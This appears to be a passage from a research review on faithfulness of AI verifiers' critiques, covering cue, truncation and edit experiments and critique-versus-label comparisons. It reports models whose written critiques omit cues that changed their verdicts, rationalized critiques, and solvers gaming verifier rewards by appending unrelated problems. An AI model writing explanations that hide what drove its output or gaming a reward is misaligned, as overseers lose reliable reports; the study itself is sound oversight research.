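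Mathematical steps suit these experiments better than stories do because a reader can check the critique. If a cue turns a right verdict into a wrong one, the critique must contain either a false claim, such as "adding 6 to both sides gives 6", or a true claim that doesn't support the verdict. A reader who does the algebra could find the error without knowing about the cue. But if the cue turns a wrong verdict into a right one, the critique may be sound and give no hint that the cue played a part. Experiments should count the two kinds of change separately.

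In an invented example, 30 of the 200 verdicts change when the experimenter adds the cue, and 10 change between the two plain runs. Of the critiques for the 30 verdicts that change with the cue, 2 mention it.

The raw shift rate is 30 / 200, or 15%. Random sampling alone changed 10 verdicts (5%) in the plain rerun, so the cue accounts for about 10 percentage points, or 20 verdicts, assuming that sampling changes verdicts about as often with the cue as without it. The difference between 30 and 10 is unlikely to be chance. McNemar's test compares the number of steps that changed only with the cue to the number that changed only on the rerun. If no step changed in both runs, the statistic is (30 − 10 − 1)² / (30 + 10), or about 9.0, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. If some steps changed in both, the statistic would be larger.

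Critiques acknowledged the cue in 2 of the 30 changed verdicts, or about 7%. Sampling probably caused roughly 10 of the 30 changes, and the critiques in those cases had nothing to acknowledge. Since we can't tell which 10 they were, the rate among the 20 changes that the cue caused could be anywhere from zero, if neither mention belongs to them, to 10%, if both do. At least 18 of those 20 critiques therefore left out the cue that changed the verdict. With so few cases, the 95% interval for 2 out of 30 runs from about 2% to 21%.

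The other 170 critiques from the cued run, where the verdict stayed the same, provide a comparison. If 12 of them mention the cue, again about 7%, then critiques mention it as often when the verdict stays the same as when it changes. The 2 mentions among the changed verdicts are then no sign that critiques disclose what influenced the verdict. Qwen3-235B's frequent references to ethnicity are a reason to make this comparison.

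That leaves 28 changed verdicts whose critiques don't mention the cue. For each, the experimenter could keep the cue in the input but replace the critique with the one from the first run without the cue, as in the teacher's note example. This would test whether the cue changed the verdict through the critique or directly.

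## Experiments that cut, corrupt or replace the critique

An experimenter can edit the critique instead of planting a cue in the input. The verifier then gives its verdict after a critique it didn't write, or after only part of its own. The verifier is using the text if its verdict changes to match the edits. A verdict that never changes may mean the critique is a rationalization, although there are other explanations.

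Most of these experiments adapt four tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The team ran them on a problem solver, a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant answering multiple-choice questions from eight datasets.

### Four edits to one critique

Suppose a critique-first step verifier writes a four-sentence critique of the step "3x = 6" before marking it incorrect: "The previous line is 3x − 6 = 12. To isolate 3x, add 6 to both sides. The right-hand side becomes 12 + 6 = 18. The step has 6 instead." The table applies the four tests to this critique.

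| Test | Edit | Verdict if it depends on the critique | Verdict if the critique is a rationalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | Keep only the first two sentences | Uncertain, since nothing has gone wrong yet | "Incorrect" |
| Inserted mistake | Change the third sentence to "The right-hand side becomes 12 − 6 = 6" and let the verifier continue | "Correct" | "Incorrect" |
| Paraphrase | Reword the opening and let the verifier continue | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
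| Filler text | Replace the critique with a row of dots | Whatever the verifier would guess without a critique | "Incorrect" |

In these tests, a verifier whose critique accurately reports a calculation it made without writing it out would behave like one that rationalizes its verdict afterward. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that a solver's reasoning can be faithful even if it comes after the decision, though it then has more ways to be unfaithful.

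An inserted mistake is informative only if it points to a different verdict. "12 + 6 = 17" is a mistake, but 17 isn't 6 either, so the step stays incorrect whether or not the verifier uses its critique. This matters less for multiple-choice questions, where a wrong number usually leads to another option. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. They changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The model carried on to 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. (It would have been slightly closer with 7.2%.)

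The paraphrase test checks whether the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. It can't separate a faithful critique from a rationalization, because the verdict should be the same in either case. In the original experiment, a language model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the solver finished it. Accuracy barely changed, so hidden information in the wording probably wasn't helping.

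Replacing reasoning with filler text, such as dots, tests whether a model benefits from the extra computation a longer text allows, regardless of its content. Lanham and colleagues' model was no more accurate with dots than with no reasoning, and on some datasets it did slightly worse. For a verifier, the test would compare its verdicts after dots with its verdicts after the real critique.

### Scoring the truncation test

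Truncation gives a whole curve. The experimenter cuts each critique at several points, forces a verdict at each cut, and counts how often it agrees with the verdict after the full critique. Here are invented results for two step verifiers:

| Share of critique kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier A: agreement | 92% | 94% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Verifier B: agreement | 55% | 60% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

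The area over the curve summarizes each row in one number. If we join the points with straight lines, the area under each quarter of the curve is 0.25 times the average of its two ends. For verifier A, the area under the whole curve is

0.25 × (0.93 + 0.95 + 0.975 + 0.995) ≈ 0.96,

which leaves 0.04 above it. For verifier B, it is

0.25 × (0.575 + 0.66 + 0.825 + 0.965) ≈ 0.76,

which leaves 0.24. A larger area over the curve means that the verdict depends more on text the experimenter removed. Verifier A would give nearly the same verdicts with no critique. Verifier B changes most between the halfway point and the three-quarter point, which is where the example critique works out 18.

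These scores can mislead if one verdict is much more common than the other. Imagine a verifier that relies entirely on its critique and marks a step correct whenever the experimenter cuts the critique short, because it has not found an error yet. If it marks 80% of steps correct after a full critique, its forced verdicts agree with its final ones 80% of the time at every cut. Its area over the curve is then 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.175, which makes it look as if it had mostly decided in advance. On a set where it marks half the steps correct after a full critique, the same verifier's forced and final verdicts agree 50% of the time, and its area is about 0.44.

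Experimenters therefore need to balance the numbers of flawed and correct steps. An unselected sample will often contain mostly correct steps, because even a flawed solution may have several before its first error. They should also report agreement separately for each final verdict. The verifier in this example would agree on every step it ends up marking correct and on none it ends up marking incorrect, which would reveal the default.

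*LIFT* (2025) measures truncation with probabilities instead of agreement, as

log p(answer | question, full reasoning) − log p(answer | question, reasoning before step i).

If a verifier gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.95 after the full critique and 0.60 after two sentences, the score is log 0.95 − log 0.60, or about 0.46 with natural logarithms. Agreement does not change, because "incorrect" is still the likelier verdict.

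Lanham and colleagues found large differences between datasets. The area over the curve was 0.44 on AQuA (algebra word problems), 0.26 on LogiQA (logic questions), and 0.02 on the easier half of ARC (grade-school science questions). These scores aren't directly comparable with those of verifiers A and B, because a model's uninformed guesses agree less often when it has four or five options instead of two verdicts. The datasets ranked in almost the same order in the test with inserted mistakes.

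How much the model relied on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning helped. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, but the model relied on it more than it did on any other dataset except AQuA. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, yet the reliance score was 0.12, the same as on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark where reasoning helped.

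Reliance on written reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied on their working less when they were larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on written reasoning when it can't get the answer without it. If so, a capable step verifier would rely on its critique least when checking steps as simple as "3x = 6", though this is an inference from models that solve problems to models that check them.

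*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) truncated and corrupted reasoning in which a model broke a question into sub-questions. Corrupting this reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought. A critique made of separate small checks might therefore influence the verdict more than a continuous paragraph would, but experiments on solvers aren't enough to infer this with confidence.

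### When a filled-in checklist should fix the grade

Editing free text often leaves it unclear what the right answer should be. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer. In the grading task, the model judges a student's whole answer to a chemistry question. It marks each of six to eight checklist items true or false, then gives a grade equal to the number marked true.

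If the model had filled in the checklist correctly, the experimenters changed it to imply a different grade. If the model had made a mistake, they replaced its checklist with the correct one. They then put the new checklist back into the model's output, kept the question and the student's answer in the context, and had the model write only the grade.

One question was about why silicon's fifth electron takes so much more energy to remove than its fourth. Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters then changed one item from true to false, the one on whether the student had correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy, and the model gave a grade of 6, as it should have.

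Across twelve models, the grade matched the model's own checklist 63% of the time on average, the edited checklist 58% of the time, and both 46% of the time. The last figure can't be higher than the first because it counts only cases that passed both tests, yet Somov and colleagues emphasize the drop between them. Many failures were also simple miscounts. Llama-3.2 3B's grade matched its own unedited checklist only 28% of the time. When the grade matched the original checklist, it followed the edit about 72% of the time.

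A code task gave a very different result. The models wrote a trace of each variable's value as a short Python function ran, then gave the function's output. For example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 4 and then 8. If an experimenter changes the 4 to a 5, a model that uses its trace should answer 10. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer matched the model's own text, the edited text, and both.

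| Model | Grading: own | Edited | Both | Code: own | Edited | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 44 | 26 | 17 | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 92 | 74 | 68 | 48 | 22 | 16 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85 | 86 | 75 | 66 | 27 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70 | 77 | 64 | 60 | 47 | 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83 | 83 | 70 | 74 | 17 | 16 |

Qwen3-235B followed most edits to the checklist but only 17% of edits to the code trace. Somov and colleagues think that capable models ignore the trace and compute the output from the function, which they can still see. The algebra case is closer to the code task than to the grading task, because a verifier that can add 6 to 12 can compute the sum from the solution and has little need for the critique's version.

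The experimenters also had a program apply the rule, so the model only had to copy its checklist into a request and the program counted the items. In most cases, the gap between how often grades matched the original checklist and how often they matched both the original and the edited one then fell below 3 points. Many models could therefore pass on an edited checklist even when they failed to apply it themselves. But the program never receives the student's answer, so the grade can't come directly from that answer, and the result doesn't show that the model would have used the checklist if it had been free to choose.

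Instructing the models to treat the intermediate text as the ultimate truth had inconsistent effects. The share of cases in which the model's grade matched both checklists rose from 52% to 63% for Qwen-3 8B but fell from 27% to 17% for Llama-3.1 8B.

Models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that fixed one, which is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to correct a grade by correcting the checklist. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the experimenters could fix a checklist only where the model had got it wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

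### How a text can help without deciding

In another of the four tasks, models checked statements against a table. Writing a database-style query first raised average accuracy from 41% to 49%, but the verdict matched both the original and the edited query only 22% of the time. The query may have helped by bringing the relevant column names and values together, so that the model could then read the verdict from the table. Similarly, a critique that copies "3x − 6 = 12" next to "3x = 6" might help a verifier notice the mismatch, even if the verdict doesn't depend on the sum in the critique. An experimenter could then change that sum from 18 to 6 and see no effect.

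The accuracy figures warrant some caution, because 41% is worse than guessing on a true-or-false task. Presumably the models often produced unusable output, and writing a query may simply have made such output less common.

Somov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 8B on the fact-checking task, training it on pairs of responses to prefer the one that followed the edited text. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of its verdicts that matched its own checklists rose from 72% to 93%. But the share that matched both the original and the edited checklist went from 31% to 29%, so the training did not make the model more likely to follow an edited checklist.

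### When solvers stop changing their answers

Truncation can also show where an answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three reasoning models' chains of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded it with its probability. For the mathematics problems, they forced the answer with a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". For gpt-oss-20b, the probability usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

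Gemma-4-26B often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its working, depending on the dataset, while gpt-oss-20b took 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the models often expressed doubt or rechecked the answer, but their confidence in it stayed high. Before the boundary, they sometimes settled on one answer and then replaced it with another, so the early working did affect the answer.

Scalena and colleagues checked this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they kept only the working up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers by up to 5, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they left that part intact and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95%.

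The study excluded problems that the model could solve without any working, and those where the working made little difference to its confidence. The boundary positions therefore describe only problems where the model needed to write out its working. In the excluded problems, the model may have had the answer before it wrote its first sentence.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, combined text edits with a test for early commitment based on the model's internal activations. After each step, they estimated the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and counted anything above 0.3 as commitment. They then compared whether the model had committed with whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

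Li and colleagues then classified the mismatches they detected. In 58.0% of them, the internal reading barely moved while the model continued to write. They examined 314 solutions containing such steps and found that the committed answer never changed during such a step. But they had selected these steps because the reading barely moved, so the stable answers partly reflect how the steps were chosen.

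Their edits are better evidence. Replacing the text of these steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. In a separate test, accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the working was cut off at one of these steps than at a random step. Position may explain some of that difference, since steps written after the model has committed to an answer tend to come late, and a later cut keeps more of the working.

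Both studies are about problem solvers, and there are reasons to expect judging a step to be different. A solver has to produce an answer that isn't in its input, often through several intermediate results. A step verifier is given the proposed result and has to choose between two verdicts. It could reach the right one while reading "3x = 6", before writing anything. Many such steps would fail Scalena and colleagues' requirement that writing make a difference.

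On the other hand, a short critique has little room for the long rechecking that follows a solver's commitment to an answer. In the four-sentence example, the decisive comparison comes at the end. Finding a subtle error in a proof may also take more written work than producing a routine line of algebra. The solver studies make early commitment in step verifiers plausible, but their rates and positions can't be applied to verifiers.

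### When the verdict only repeats the prose

A verdict's probability might be an easier way to tell when the verifier made its choice. If "correct" and "incorrect" were both likely just before the verdict, the verifier would still have been undecided. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tried this with judges that checked whole claims against evidence. The format required the judges to write their reasoning before labeling each claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence.

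In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict never had a probability below 0.99998. For 57 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, the judge chose "supported" or "refuted", and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the judge's prose already contained the decision and that the verdict only repeated it.

But the verdict would be nearly certain whether the judge reached it before or while writing the critique. Xu didn't edit the critique, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two. Forcing a verdict after each sentence, as Scalena and colleagues did with solvers, would be more informative.

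The result also matters for how researchers cut a critique. If they leave in a sentence such as "The step is incorrect", the verifier can copy its verdict from that sentence, so a high probability for that verdict isn't evidence that the earlier sentences influenced it. Lanham and colleagues avoided paraphrasing a complete chain of thought for the same reason, since it nearly always ended by stating the answer. Such copying may also be one reason ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, although ThinkPRM checks steps, whereas Xu's judges checked claims.

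Xu also found that a judge's written evidence doesn't always constrain its verdict. In a two-stage version, the judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then received its own list and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 27 claims that the dataset labelled as conflicting, and had listed evidence against its choice for 18 of them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. A judge can reasonably list evidence and decide that it is outweighed, so these verdicts don't necessarily contradict the lists, but a reader who saw only the lists could not have predicted the verdicts.

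### Unnatural text, silent repairs and spare reasons

A capable verifier would almost never write "12 − 6 = 6" after "add 6 to both sides", so its response to that sentence may reflect confusion more than its usual habits. Scalena and colleagues and *LIFT* both give this as a reason to prefer truncation, which leaves only the model's own words. Truncation is also somewhat unnatural, because a verifier doesn't normally stop halfway through a critique, and the request for a verdict pushes it to choose when it might have kept checking.

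An edit can also give a sentence influence that the original didn't have. When Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers after the commitment boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs, even though the unaltered text there had seemed to have almost no effect. A harmless recheck can become misleading once its numbers are wrong. A verdict that changes after an inserted mistake therefore shows that the critique can sway the verifier, but not that the original sentence decided the verdict.

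The verifier may also notice a mistake and repair it. If it is allowed to continue after "12 − 6 = 6", it might write "That should be 12 + 6, which is 18" and mark the step incorrect. The verdict is unchanged, but it would be wrong to count this as rationalization, because the verdict may well depend on the new sentence. Lanham and colleagues let their solver continue writing, so such repairs could appear in the text. Somov and colleagues allowed only the final answer, so the model could not write out a repair. A test of a step verifier should count written repairs separately from cases in which the verifier accepts the false sum in writing and marks the step incorrect anyway.

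Silent repair leaves no such trace. The verifier may recalculate 18 from the solution when it gives its verdict. That would be a large direct effect of the solution on the verdict, which is not necessarily a defect.

An unchanged verdict may also mean that the critique contains more than one good reason. Suppose the critique contains two checks. The first is that adding 6 gives 18, and the second is that if 3x were 6, the previous line would read 6 − 6 = 12, which is false. Either check is enough to reject the step, so deleting one may leave the verdict unchanged even if the verifier uses both. To test for this, an experimenter has to remove the checks separately and then together. If the verdict changes only when both are removed, either check was enough to sustain it, and deleting only one would have made the critique look like a rationalization.

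### Editing one critique in a chain

Step verifiers often write their critiques one after another in a single text, so changing one can affect the rest. If an edit to the critique of "3x = 6" changes the verdict from "incorrect" to "correct", a verifier like ThinkPRM, which stops at the first error, will go on to judge "x = 2". The two runs then contain different numbers of verdicts, so the difference between their final scores combines several effects.

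A verifier that judges every step has a related problem. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that one "incorrect" makes later ones more likely, so an edit to the second step's critique can change the third step's verdict without changing what the verifier writes about the third step. The following invented probabilities of "incorrect" for "x = 2" show how an experimenter could separate these influences:

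| Verdict on "3x = 6" | Critique of "x = 2": "6 ÷ 3 = 2, so it follows" | Critique of "x = 2": "6 ÷ 3 = 3, so it does not follow" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| correct | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| incorrect | 0.40 | 0.92 |

With the accurate critique, changing only the earlier verdict raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.40. Changing only the critique shifts it by 0.75 when the earlier verdict is "correct" and by 0.52 when it is "incorrect". Editing the second step's critique and letting the verifier rewrite everything after it would mix these effects.

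The experimenter can avoid this by holding all earlier verdicts fixed and editing only the critique of the step under test. Alternatively, the verifier can judge each step in a fresh context that contains the solution but no earlier critiques. This isolates the critique better, but it also removes the earlier verdicts the verifier normally sees, so the verifier may rely on its critique more or less than usual.

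## Comparisons of verifiers with and without a critique

A developer can compare the accuracy of a verifier that gives only verdicts with that of a verifier that also writes critiques. If the two are equally accurate, a verifier doesn't need to write a critique to judge that well. If the verifier without critiques is less accurate, writing the critique helped, though the critique may still misstate the reasons for the verdict.

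A verifier that writes a critique and one that doesn't can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts on many steps. If each judges 80 of 100 steps correctly, they may make the same 20 mistakes, or they may disagree on as many as 40 steps. Most of these comparisons also involve two separately trained models, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the first verifier ignores its critique. The second may have learned to judge steps without one.

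### Step verifiers trained on the same labels

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained step verifiers with and without critiques on the same data. They started with 8,000 mathematics problems and eight solutions to each by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times, writing a critique and then a label for each step. For each solution, the team kept one check whose labels matched the majority label at every step, which left about 63,000 checks.

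They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write the critiques and labels from these checks, and another to write only the labels. Both copies ended with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The team also trained a pair on data from a single check per solution. The table gives their F1 scores on the parts of ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest error in a solution.

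| Problems | 16 checks: labels only | 16 checks: with critiques | One check: labels only | One check: with critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 72.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| MATH | 67.9 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 63.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 64.5 | 63.9 | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 65.7 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | 67.5 | 65.7 | 63.9 | 59.8 |

With 400 to 1,000 solutions in each part, chance could explain a gap of a point or two. But Rahman and colleagues made their training data in six ways, and the labels-only verifier averaged 1.6 to 4.1 points higher each time. These step verifiers didn't need to write critiques to judge well.

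Written reasoning still influenced the labels-only verifier's training, because Qwen3-32B wrote a critique before each label. The verifier learned to predict those labels but not to write critiques.

Writing a critique may even have made the verdicts worse. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, so a one-token label after a 40-token critique is only about 2% of what the model learns to predict. Khalifa and colleagues also warn that a verifier writing from left to right can commit to a judgement too early. Once it has written a false sentence, it must either build on it or retract it.

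The critiques may also have been too short to help with hard calculations. In Rahman and colleagues' instructions to Qwen3-32B, a sample critique for a compound-interest problem rejects 1.419067227 as the value of 1.0175²⁰ and gives the correct value, 1.41478, without showing any working. A verifier that copies this style has to produce the number almost immediately, so writing the critique first gives it little more chance to calculate than going straight to the verdict would.

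### Why critiques helped when the verifier became a reward

Rahman and colleagues next used the verifiers to train a problem solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the ranking reversed. The solver averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the critique-writing verifier and 44.1% when trained with the labels-only verifier. It averaged 43.9% when rewarded for correct final answers, a method that requires knowing those answers.

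The solver never received the critiques that the team credits with giving "richer feedback". In this experiment, each solution scored 1 if the verifier's final verdict was yes and the format was valid, and 0 otherwise. A critique could therefore help only by changing the verdict.

ProcessBench scores only the position of the earliest error, not that final verdict. A verifier that misses the error in "3x = 6" and rejects "x = 2" instead gets no credit, although it would rightly deny the solver a reward. If the critique-writing verifier was worse at locating errors but better at detecting that a solution contains one, it could score lower on ProcessBench and still provide the better reward. Comparing the two verifiers' yes-or-no accuracy on the solver's own solutions would test this.

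A reward also has to tell apart several attempts at the same problem. The solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the training method converted their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If the verifier passes 4 of the 16 solutions, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passed solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If the verifier passes all 16, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. A verifier can do well on ProcessBench, which mixes solutions by twelve models, and still be poor at separating one solver's good attempts from its bad ones.

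Solvers in training drift towards whatever earns rewards, and in one case critiques did not stop them from fooling the verifier. Before the team imposed format rules, solvers learned to follow a failed attempt with an unrelated problem they could solve. Within 50 to 100 training steps, both step verifiers were giving nearly perfect rewards, while the solvers' accuracy on the test problems fell to almost zero. A third verifier, trained to give only a yes or no on the whole solution, did not fail until about step 400.

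Luck in answering the test problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 3.3-point gap comes from one attempt per problem, and the solvers differ by a single problem on each of the two AIME competitions. But Rahman and colleagues also report accuracy over 16 attempts per problem, where the averages are 45.2% and 40.3%, a gap of 4.9 points. Training the solvers again might still give a different result.

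Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared creative-writing judges that reasoned before choosing between two stories with judges that gave only a choice. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs. But when the judges' outputs were used as training rewards, the answer-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight comparisons, according to a separate reference judge.

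That result is weaker than its 7-to-1 count makes it look. The team trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning and the others by imitation, so the two groups differed in training as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning. The reference judge was an answer-only model from the same family and may have shared the answer-only judges' biases. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of outputs, the answer-only side won 42, close to an even split.

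Neither reversal shows whether a verdict follows from its critique. Even if critiques improve the rewards, the benefit could come from extra computation or from any other text that shifts the verdict.

### When the verifier knows the final answer

For one of its six datasets, the ScalePRM team let Qwen3-32B see the correct final answer while checking solutions. Verifiers trained on this data scored 66.4 without critiques and 63.2 with them. Those trained on majority labels scored higher, at 67.5 without critiques and 65.7 with them. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer leads the checker to judge steps by the outcome, so it passes flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and rejects sound steps when it ends wrongly.

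Suppose a solution to 3(x − 2) = 12 goes from "3x − 6 = 12" to "3x = 6" and then to "x = 6". Both later steps are wrong, but the final answer is right. An anchored checker would pass "3x = 6" and have to justify it, perhaps by writing "this correctly isolates 3x". That critique is a rationalization, and a verifier trained on it would learn to write similar ones.

The scores are weaker evidence of anchoring than the explanation implies. The majority labels needed 16 checks per solution. Data from a single check without the answer scored 63.9 and 59.8, and data made with the answer scored 2.5 and 3.4 points higher. Anchoring may have spoiled some labels, but seeing the answer seems to have improved more. The team also labelled 788 steps by hand. The majority labels agreed with theirs 89% of the time, and the single-check labels 76%. A direct test of anchoring would compare labels made with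 the answer visible to hand labels, looking only at wrong steps in solutions that reach the correct answer.

In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues trained a better verifier when the model writing its training critiques could see a full reference solution. The critic can compare each step with that solution, whereas a final answer alone mostly helps it check the outcome.

### Where written reasoning improves accuracy

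Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study is the older evidence in favour of critiques. They trained verifiers on grade-school mathematics to judge whole solutions. One was a classifier that gave only a number, another answered yes or no directly, and a third, GenRM-CoT, wrote a critique before its verdict. The direct verifier did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, and GenRM-CoT did better than either. When each verifier picked the best of 32 solutions, GenRM-CoT's lead over the classifier grew with the level of the mathematics, from 0.5 points on elementary mathematics to 1.3 on high-school mathematics, 3.1 on college mathematics, and 3.5 on abstract algebra.

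GenRM-CoT normally averages its score over 32 critiques, so it uses far more computation than the classifier. But it also beat the classifier on college mathematics with a single critique.

One example suggests that the critiques affected the verdict. A solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The classifier gives the solution a score of 0.827. GenRM-CoT computes the correct constant in one critique and rejects the solution, but its average score over the 32 critiques is 0.438. Individual scores are usually near 0 or 1, so some critiques probably led to a yes and others to a no. The solution was the same every time, so the differences must have come through the text the verifier wrote.

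That still doesn't mean the reasons in the text affected the verdict. The text includes marks on individual steps, and the verifier might have picked a mark more or less at random and then based its final verdict on that mark.

A verifier that benefits from writing critiques can also write one that is partly wrong. In another example, GenRM-CoT rejects a solution's sum of 4, 2 and 1.5 hours, saying the solution should have converted 90 minutes to hours. The solution had already done so, and the critique's corrected total is the same 7.5 hours. The final verdict of "No" is right only because the solution later fails to convert the minutes.

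Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM, a step verifier that writes critiques, with a classifier built from the same base model. They trained the classifier on about 712,000 step labels and ThinkPRM on 8,000. When the two selected solutions, ThinkPRM did better mainly on competition problems at difficulty levels 3 to 5 of 5 and on physics questions at levels 2 to 4. The verifiers also differ in training and output format, so the critiques may not account for the whole advantage.

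In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept ThinkPRM unchanged but made it continue checking 200 Omni-MATH solutions by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again". Its accuracy improved as it wrote more, and its F1 score exceeded the classifier's by 15 points. Some verdicts must have changed after the first round of checking, which would not happen if the verifier always settled on its verdict before writing. The extra text may have helped through its content or simply by allowing more computation.

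Writing before choosing can also make judges more accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges on pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark, using the same prompts with thinking mode off and then on. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

| Category | 0.6B: off | On | 1.7B: off | On | 4B: off | On |
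| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 64.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 44.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 | 48.1 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 | 70.3 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 |

Jayarao and colleagues say the gap is largest on hard chat, but thinking helps the two bigger models more on reasoning. On safety, a written rubric helped those two models more than thinking did. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% with the rubric and with thinking turned off. A judge given explicit criteria may have less to work out in writing.

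Thinking also made that judge's choices more consistent when the experimenters added irrelevant cues. Consistency rose from 86.6% to 91.8% when the cue was a claim that 90% of people preferred one response. When the cue was a label naming each response's supposed author, consistency rose from 91.2% to 93.2% overall but fell slightly in both chat categories. These differences came from the thinking, so they are little evidence about any short explanation that accompanies a judge's choice.

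A verifier may also stop writing critiques without being told to. In CoVerRL, a reinforcement-learning study, the verifier without a thinking mode collapsed to one-line verdicts. An overseer would then have no critique to read, but the collapse doesn't show that longer critiques would have determined the verdicts.

### Difficulty and length

Zhang and colleagues and Khalifa and colleagues found that writing a critique helps more on harder material. Jayarao and colleagues found the same for their larger judges. This fits the earlier finding that solvers relied less on their written working when the problems were easy.

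*ScalePRM* does not fit the pattern, because critiques reduced accuracy most on the hardest problems. Averaged over its six datasets, the labels-only verifier led by 0.5 points on MATH and 2.5 on grade-school problems, but by 3.3 on OlympiadBench and 5.4 on Omni-MATH.

Length may explain part of this. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens about a solution, trying alternatives and returning to doubtful steps. The sample critiques in Rahman and colleagues' instructions have only a few sentences per step. On a hard step, a critique that short may contain an assertion without the work needed to support it. Rahman and colleagues also started from a model that wasn't trained for long reasoning, and they suggest trying one that was.

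Longer critiques aren't always better. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to verify solutions without further training, its accurate critiques usually had fewer than 3,000 tokens. Many of the inaccurate ones had 7,000 to 8,000, often because the model repeated itself or failed to stop.

GenRM-CoT's critiques are fairly short, but they helped. The critique-free verifiers it was compared with were trained only on whether whole solutions were right, while GenRM-CoT was trained on critiques that also discussed individual steps. Some of its advantage may therefore come from this training rather than from writing a critique when it judges a solution. Rahman and colleagues removed this difference by training both of their step verifiers on labels for every step.

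If writing a critique matters mainly on hard cases, a verifier could write one only for those cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a reward model that uses its internal uncertainty to decide when to reason. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 79.2% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and 70.7% on the hard part of the test. The model also uses a separate scorer to choose among lines of reasoning, so these results don't isolate the effect of skipping written reasoning on easy cases.

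A cleaner experiment would train the same base model three times on the same step labels, with no critiques, short critiques and long critiques, then report accuracy by step difficulty. Without that experiment, it is plausible but unproven that critiques help when a step is hard and the critique is long enough to work through it.

### One confident sentence at the end

Writing a critique can also give a verifier a weakness it wouldn't otherwise have. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* compares three reward models that score whole responses, all trained on the same critique data. One produces a number directly, one writes only a score, and the third writes a critique before its score. Of six superficial changes to the responses, five lowered the scores from all three models. The sixth, adding a confident closing sentence, raised only the critique-writing model's score, by 0.20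 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.30).

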